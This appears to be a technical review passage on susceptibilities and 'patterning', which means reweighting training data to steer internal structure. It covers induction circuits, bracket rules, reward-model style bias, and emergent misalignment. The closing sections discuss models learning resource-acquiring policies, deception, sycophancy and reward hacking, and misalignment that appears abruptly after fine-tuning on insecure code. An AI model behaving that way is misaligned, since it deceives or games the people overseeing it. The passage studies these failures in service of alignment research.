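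The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues recalculated the susceptibilities with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that the groups are not specific to one model, though tokens with similar contexts might stay together in any competent language model. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, when they ran the search directly on the larger models. They suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models and that the patterns may overlap more.

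### How much comes from the posterior?

Gordon and colleagues also repeated the analysis with nβ = 0. This removes the loss from the sampling distribution and leaves a Gaussian distribution, equally wide in every direction, around the trained weights.

| Measure | Localized posterior | Gaussian cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 510 | 288 |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Variety of tokens within a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |
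| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |

Multiplying the number of clusters by their average size gives about 498,000 tokens in clusters for the posterior and 163,000 for the Gaussian cloud. The Gaussian cloud also lost some distinctions between roles. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, and neither did the brackets that open HTML tags, although one cluster for closing tags remained.

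The survival of so much structure is to be expected, because setting nβ to zero removes the loss from the sampling distribution but not from the covariance, which still compares the model's loss with its loss on each token. The theory of modes also uses only the linearity of covariance, so it holds for both the Gaussian cloud and the posterior. The evidence that the posterior matters is therefore the difference between the two columns, especially the disappearance of distinctions between uses of the same token, rather than the existence of interpretable clusters.

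However, the posterior and the Gaussian cloud differ in the size of their fluctuations as well as their shape. Gordon and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 3, so the loss constrains the weights more strongly than the pull towards their trained values only in directions where the curvature exceeds 100. In flatter directions, the two distributions are similar. In a direction with a curvature of 1,000, the variance is 1/3,300 under the posterior and 1/300 under the Gaussian cloud. In the quadratic approximation, fluctuations in this direction alone raise the average loss by 0.15 under the posterior and 1.67 under the Gaussian cloud.

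The Gaussian samples may therefore have performed worse partly because they damaged the model more. A narrower Gaussian cloud that raised the loss by the same amount as the posterior would be a fairer control. If it yielded about 510 clusters, most of the posterior's apparent benefit would come from choosing a suitable amount of noise. The posterior probably contributes something, but it is unclear how much depends on the shape of the loss landscape.

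### Networks trained on physical data

Unlike text, physical systems often have a natural parameter, such as a density or a field strength, that one can vary to change the data distribution. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) used this to make a prediction that they could test by retraining.

They first studied percolation on a 16 × 16 grid. Each site is occupied with probability h, and they kept only grids in which a connected path of occupied sites ran from bottom to top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to predict the sites one at a time, from grids with h between 0.35 and 0.6. The observable was the loss on grids of density h, and the push was a small change in h. Differentiating the loss with respect to h gives

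χ = −(1/(h(1 − h))) Cov_w(φ, Cov_x(N, ℓ))

where φ is the observable, N is the number of occupied sites in a grid x and ℓ is the loss on that grid. The inner covariance runs over grids and the outer one over sampled weights.

The total susceptibility was negative at low densities, positive at high densities and close to zero near the average training density of 0.475. Its magnitude shrank at every density as training continued. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the model adjusting to the whole range of densities, which reveals little about percolation itself.

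They then included only the loss at critical sites, which must be occupied for a path to exist, given the sites already seen. This part of the susceptibility was positive at every density and largest at low ones. They inferred that a model would learn percolation faster from low-density grids. To test this, they retrained the model on data weighted towards low or high densities and measured the tallest connected cluster in the grids it generated. Models trained mostly on low-density grids did learn faster, and those trained mostly on high-density grids learned more slowly.

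The experiment confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. A simpler argument might have given the same answer. At low density a grid has few spare paths, so more sites are probably critical and each grid contains more information about the rule. Hitchcock and colleagues did compare the susceptibility with the loss, the size of the gradient and the overlap between gradients. None predicted the result as cleanly as the susceptibility did, though the overlap showed a somewhat similar pattern.

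Their second system was a box of colliding particles, and the network had to predict the particles' positions and momenta a short time later. This system has no natural parameter to vary, so they introduced one, h, by multiplying the probability of each state x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ is the total collision force. Raising h gives more weight to states with strong collisions.

Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads was positive, so more collisions would have raised their expected loss. It turned negative at about the time the error on colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so the change was visible only when the observable was restricted to the attention heads. It was predictable that the heads would be involved, because only they carry information between particles in this architecture. The result is still a useful check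 that a component's susceptibility can detect a known change, but Hitchcock and colleagues did not intervene on the heads, retrain on different collision rates, or systematically test how sensitive either result was to the sampler's settings.

### What retraining has yet to test

Baker and colleagues did not retrain their language model on a changed mix of data to test whether the heads responded as predicted. Their closest numerical check compared averages of per-token susceptibilities with estimates for whole datasets, which used a perturbation that mixed in 10% new data. The per-token averages should therefore be ten times the whole-dataset estimates. The fitted slope was 9.79 and the correlation was 0.96. This supports breaking susceptibilities down by token, but both estimates came from sampling around the same trained network and could share the same errors.

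A head's susceptibility approximates the rate at which its LLC changes as the data change, so a more direct test would be to train several copies of the small transformer on data containing slightly more code, measure each head's LLC, and compare the average changes with the predictions. Several copies are necessary because, as Truong points out, the method gives a posterior average but no independent training runs for judging whether a response is repeatable. A demanding alternative is to choose a desired response first and work backwards to the data. *Patterning* (2026) does this by inverting the response matrix, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) does it to reduce bias in reward models, which score other models' answers.

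## Reweighting training data to produce a chosen change

A response matrix predicts how a set of observables will shift if we change the training data. Patterning uses the matrix in reverse, to calculate a change in the data that should produce a chosen shift. George Wang and Daniel Murfet introduced the method in *Patterning* in January 2026. They call it the dual of interpretability because it aims to produce internal structure in a network with the same mathematics that researchers use to study that structure.

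### From a desired shift to a set of weights

Let χ have one row for each observable and one column for each training example. If we change the weights of the examples by small amounts dh, the observables shift by

dμ = χ·dh

up to a constant factor. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many choices of dh produce the same shift. The pseudo-inverse of χ picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. If the rows of χ are independent, it is

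dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

This example has two observables, A and B, and three training examples. Each entry below is the shift in one observable per unit of extra weight on one training example.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose we want A to rise by 0.3 and B to stay the same. The formula gives weight changes of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. A then rises by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and B changes by −0.1 + 0.1 = 0. Raising only the weight of example 1, by 0.3, would have the same effect on A and B, but the sum of the squared weight changes would be 0.09 instead of 0.06, and the total weight of the data would increase.

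The method works poorly when two observables respond to the data in nearly the same way. If B's row were 0.9, 0.1 and −1, the same target would require changes of 1.1, −1.9 and 0.8. Example 2, starting from a weight of 1, would then have a weight of −0.9, so training would have to make the model worse at it. Small errors in χ would also change the required weights a lot. Elliott and Murfet suggest adding a constant to the diagonal of χχᵀ, as in ridge regression, which limits the weights but misses the target slightly. They also note that experiments so far have used the pseudo-inverse only for the direction of the change, with its size chosen separately.

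### Hastening or blocking an induction circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on the two-layer transformer whose second principal component pairs repeated sequences in the data with the induction circuit. When the target lies along one component, the pseudo-inverse reduces to the matching pattern in the data. Strengthening the circuit therefore means giving more weight to the tokens that score most negatively on the second component.

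They multiplied the loss on the tokens with the most negative scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, kept the weight of tokens with positive scores at 1, and trained four models at each setting. With a factor of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With factors of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and more strongly. Ordinary models typically had one induction head, while those trained with a factor of 4 often had three. A factor of 0 also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly selective.

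The effect was in the predicted direction, but a simpler rule would probably have worked too. The tokens in question mostly continue phrases that appeared earlier in the text, and training that gives no credit for predicting repetitions does little to teach a model to predict them. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to fall for larger models.

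### Choosing between two solutions

Their second experiment is more interesting because two different rules fit the training data perfectly. Small transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training set left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are badly nested, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because it accepts them only if it is counting.

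Both solutions reach zero training loss, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). Wang and Murfet treated the LLC of each solution as an observable and aimed to raise one and lower the other. If the two rows of χ have the same length, the best change to an example's weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities.

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 examples on models that had learned each rule and looked for the largest differences. Two kinds of sequence stood out. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should raise the LLC of the nesting solution. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind and spend most of their length with more brackets closed than opened. These should raise the LLC of the counting solution. They generated thousands of new sequences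 of each kind, replaced some of the original incorrect sequences with them, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | 0.497 |

Both datasets shifted the models in the intended direction, and the almost nested sequences eliminated the nesting solution. Someone who knew the two rules might have chosen the almost equal sequences by hand, since they are near misses for counting but obvious failures of nesting. The almost nested sequences are near misses for both rules, so it is less obvious that they would favour counting. The susceptibilities were more useful in that case.

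The LLC explanation was less well supported. The almost equal sequences should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered it more for the nesting solution. The difference between the two LLCs still changed in the predicted direction, which may be why retraining worked. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction.

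### Debiasing a reward model

Later in 2026, *Patterning in Practice*, by George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet, applied the method to a practical problem. Developers often train language models to give answers that a reward model scores highly, and reward models tend to prefer long answers and elaborate formatting. The bias starts in the data, because people choose the longer answer in 56–63% of the pairs in open preference datasets, and training amplifies it.

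They trained a reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from the Skywork preference dataset. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which has 1,327 prompts with right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the Easy split the right answer has the richer style, in the Hard split the wrong answer does, and in the Normal split the styles match. A model that judged only content would score about the same on all three splits.

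The observables were the losses on the three splits. Wang, Donoway and Murfet set the target at 2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard, so that the model would get worse where style helps it and better where style misleads it. They chose this target and its overall strength after trying several. The resulting weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56. For the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then retrained the model with five random seeds.

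A second version used 15 observables, the losses on the three splits for each of five kinds of prompt.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, reweighting shrank the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. The model gained 14.2 points on Hard, with a standard error of 1.2, so the gain is well established for this model. But it lost almost exactly as much on Easy. The reweighting removed much of the model's preference for style, but the Normal split showed no improvement in judging content. The effect depended strongly on the subject. For chat, the model ended up at about 66% on both Easy and Hard, while for code little changed.

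### Tracing a side effect

The largest side effect was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer helpfully rather than refuse. Accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected that the 44-point drop came from training pairs of the same form, in which the rejected answer is a short refusal and the chosen one is at least twice as long. These 2,112 pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had their labels swapped, so the model had learned from hundreds of examples to prefer refusals to helpful answers. When they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13 points, while the gain on Hard stayed at 14.6 points. This is good evidence for the diagnosis. It also shows an advantage of working through the data,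 since a person can read the pair that each weight belongs to.

The version with 15 observables avoided this side effect without manual repair, but its RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the repaired version. Its overall RM-Bench score rose. This is consistent with a more detailed target fitting the benchmark more closely and other data less well.

### Transfer and a cheaper competitor

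Wang, Donoway and Murfet reused the weights from the 9B model to train other models. With the three-observable weights, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, so transfer within the Gemma family could let developers do this once on a small model and reuse the weights. The weak result for Llama suggests that the weights don't depend only on the data.

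SteerRM, a method by Sun and others, reduces the same bias without any training. It finds formatting features with a sparse autoencoder and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Wang, Donoway and Murfet report that its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points in the main experiments, and 13.2 when it used samples from RM-Bench to find the features. The 10.3-point gain came with a loss of only 5.5 points on Easy. The figures for the two methods come from different reward models, so they don't show which is better, but SteerRM needs much less compute.

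Better data can raise scores far more than either method. A Llama-based reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scores 93.5% on Hard and 96.9% on Normal. Patterning is therefore most attractive when new data is hard to get.

### Overlap, length and size

Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the same RM-Bench questions to define the target and measure the result, so the gain on Hard does not show improvement on unseen questions. With three observables, the weights combine only three patterns, one for each split, which limits how closely they can fit individual prompts. They could still depend on quirks of the language model that rewrote the answers in different styles. RewardBench 2 has separate questions, but the researchers consulted it when choosing the target and strength. A simple improvement would be to calculate the weights from half of the RM-Bench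 prompts and test on the other half.

It is less clear whether the susceptibilities do better than a simple rule about length. In one run, Wang, Donoway and Murfet gave pairs less weight the longer the chosen answer was relative to the rejected one. Accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy and rose to 72.0% on Hard, while RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points. They conclude that weighting by length alone performs far worse.

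However, their length rule was about 19 times stronger than the trend with length in the patterning weights. They set its slope by dividing by −0.23, the correlation between the patterning weights and the difference in length. A chosen answer one standard deviation longer than usual therefore gets a weight of about −1.5, which reverses the label and counts the example one and a half times. They acknowledge that a gentler rule might do better, so the comparison doesn't show that patterning beats a well-tuned length rule. The 15-observable weights are better evidence that length doesn't fully explain the improvement, since they had almost no correlation with length and still raised Hard accuracy by 10 points.

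The sampler uses γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300, which makes localization even stronger than in the image test of Kreer and colleagues. It outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below about 167. Gradient similarity might therefore produce much the same weights as sampling the posterior, with a small fraction of the compute.

The intervention was far too strong for a first-order prediction to give the size of the changes accurately. Taken literally, the three-observable target called for the Easy loss to rise by about 2, the Normal loss to fall by about 1, and the Hard loss to fall by about 2. Both falls are larger than the entire loss of a reward model that gives both answers the same score, which is 0.69, and no loss can fall below zero. Accuracy on the Normal split should have improved, but it fell by 1.5 points.

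Results for a weaker target confirm that the effects did not scale as a linear theory predicts. The target change was 60% smaller on Hard and 20% smaller on Easy, but the gain on Hard shrank by only about a third, to 9.2 points, and the loss on Easy halved, to 6.8 points.

The 15-observable version allows a finer check because it had a separate target for each kind of prompt. For each kind, the target was for the Easy loss to rise and the Hard loss to fall by the same amount.

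| Kind of prompt | Relative target | Change in Easy accuracy (points) | Change in Hard accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

All ten changes went in the intended direction, though the smallest are within the noise. Their sizes had little relation to the targets. Code had the largest target but hardly moved, and mathematics moved most. Accuracy differs from loss, and the model had little room to improve on harmful requests, but these facts can hardly explain the contrast between code and mathematics. Wang, Donoway and Murfet say that linear response supplied only the direction, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the theory.

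### The case for alignment

Wang and Murfet want to use patterning to control how AI systems generalize. They argue that current alignment methods shape a model's behavior through its training data without controlling its internal structure. Several structures can fit the same data but behave differently in new situations, so good behavior in training doesn't show that the model has learned what its developers intended. For this reason, Murfet and others had argued in 2025 that alignment requires understanding how data shapes structure.

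Wang and Murfet also give a reason to expect unwanted structures. The posterior can give more weight to a simple policy than to a more successful but complicated one. If an agent earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner, "go to the corner" may be simpler than "go to the cheese". A policy of acquiring resources helps in many environments, so it too may be simpler to represent than the best policy for each task. They describe two possible future uses of patterning. It could counter this preference for simplicity by adding examples that make the unwanted policy more complex, and it might enforce a constraint, for instance that no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data.

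The bracket experiment supports their premise well, because its models behaved identically on the training data and differently elsewhere. Their claim that alignment *requires* control over internal structure is harder to accept. Masud and Parvez reduced emergent misalignment more than 20-fold by excluding certain tokens from training, without measuring internal structure. The reward-model study doesn't test the claim either, since its targets were benchmark losses, which describe behavior.

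Specifying the target may be the hardest part. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet had models that had learned each rule. For style bias, they had a benchmark that varies style while keeping the content fixed. Nobody has an equally clean contrast for deception, and Wang, Donoway and Murfet expect even sycophancy and reward hacking to be harder to separate from real quality. The argument also assumes SGD tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis.

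### Emergent misalignment as a hard case

If an unwanted behavior appears suddenly, a first-order prediction may miss it. Suppose the posterior gives an aligned solution 99% of the probability and a misaligned one 1%, and replacing all the training data would raise the log-odds of the misaligned solution by 10. The misaligned share initially grows at a rate of 10 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.1, so the linear forecast for full replacement is about 11%, while the true figure is 99.6%. Sampling around the aligned network would be even less informative, because the measured susceptibility is zero if the samples never reach the misaligned solution.

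Emergent misalignment sometimes appears abruptly during fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the two versions gave similarly aligned answers until step 8 of about 40. The insecure version's alignment then dropped sharply, finishing about 3 points lower on a ten-point scale. A straight line through the early alignment scores would not have predicted this drop, even though the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8.

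The outcome also varied between runs. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. In one of them, Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A theory of average responses could at best predict how often such runs become misaligned.

Even when a model changes suddenly during training, the final result could still vary smoothly with the share of bad examples, so a linear response to the data remains possible. Experiments that vary this share suggest that the result often doesn't change smoothly. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic loss of both safety and technical performance in GPT-4o when 10% of the fine-tuning data was wrong. Paulo and colleagues found that 1% of their bad career advice had little effect, while 5% produced about as much misalignment as the whole dataset.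 Beyond that point the response is nearly flat, which is why removing a random fifth of the data had made almost no difference. A linear extrapolation from that result would predict that removing all of the data also changes almost nothing, but the original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time.

The smaller number of training steps explains part of this threshold. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to keep the number of steps constant, the most influential 1% alone produced most of the misalignment, and the least influential 1% produced hardly any. So the ranking helped predict misalignment even where the amount of bad data predicted it poorly.

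A smooth response can also be missed if the observable is badly chosen. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed fish recipes containing poisonous ingredients with harmless recipes for other food. The harmless recipes could suppress misalignment on ordinary questions, but it reappeared when the prompt contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and became more common as the share of harmful recipes rose from 10% to 30%. A developer who used patterning to improve the average answer to ordinary questions could miss this misalignment.

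Physicists detect sudden transitions with order parameters, quantities such as the magnetization of a magnet that are near zero on one side of the transition and not on the other. Arnold and Lörch applied this idea to emergent misalignment in 2025 by splitting the change in a model's behavior into parts. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch found alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change and deteriorates last, after the largest changes in style and persona. If this order holds generally, persona would be a better observable than alignment for an early forecast.

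Data attribution has so far been tested mainly after the transition. Paulo and colleagues calculated their scores from the answers of an already misaligned model, so the scores could help fix the next training run but could not have predicted the first failure. A forecast would have to start from a checkpoint such as step 8 of DeepSeek-V3.1 and predict which changes to the remaining data would keep the model aligned.
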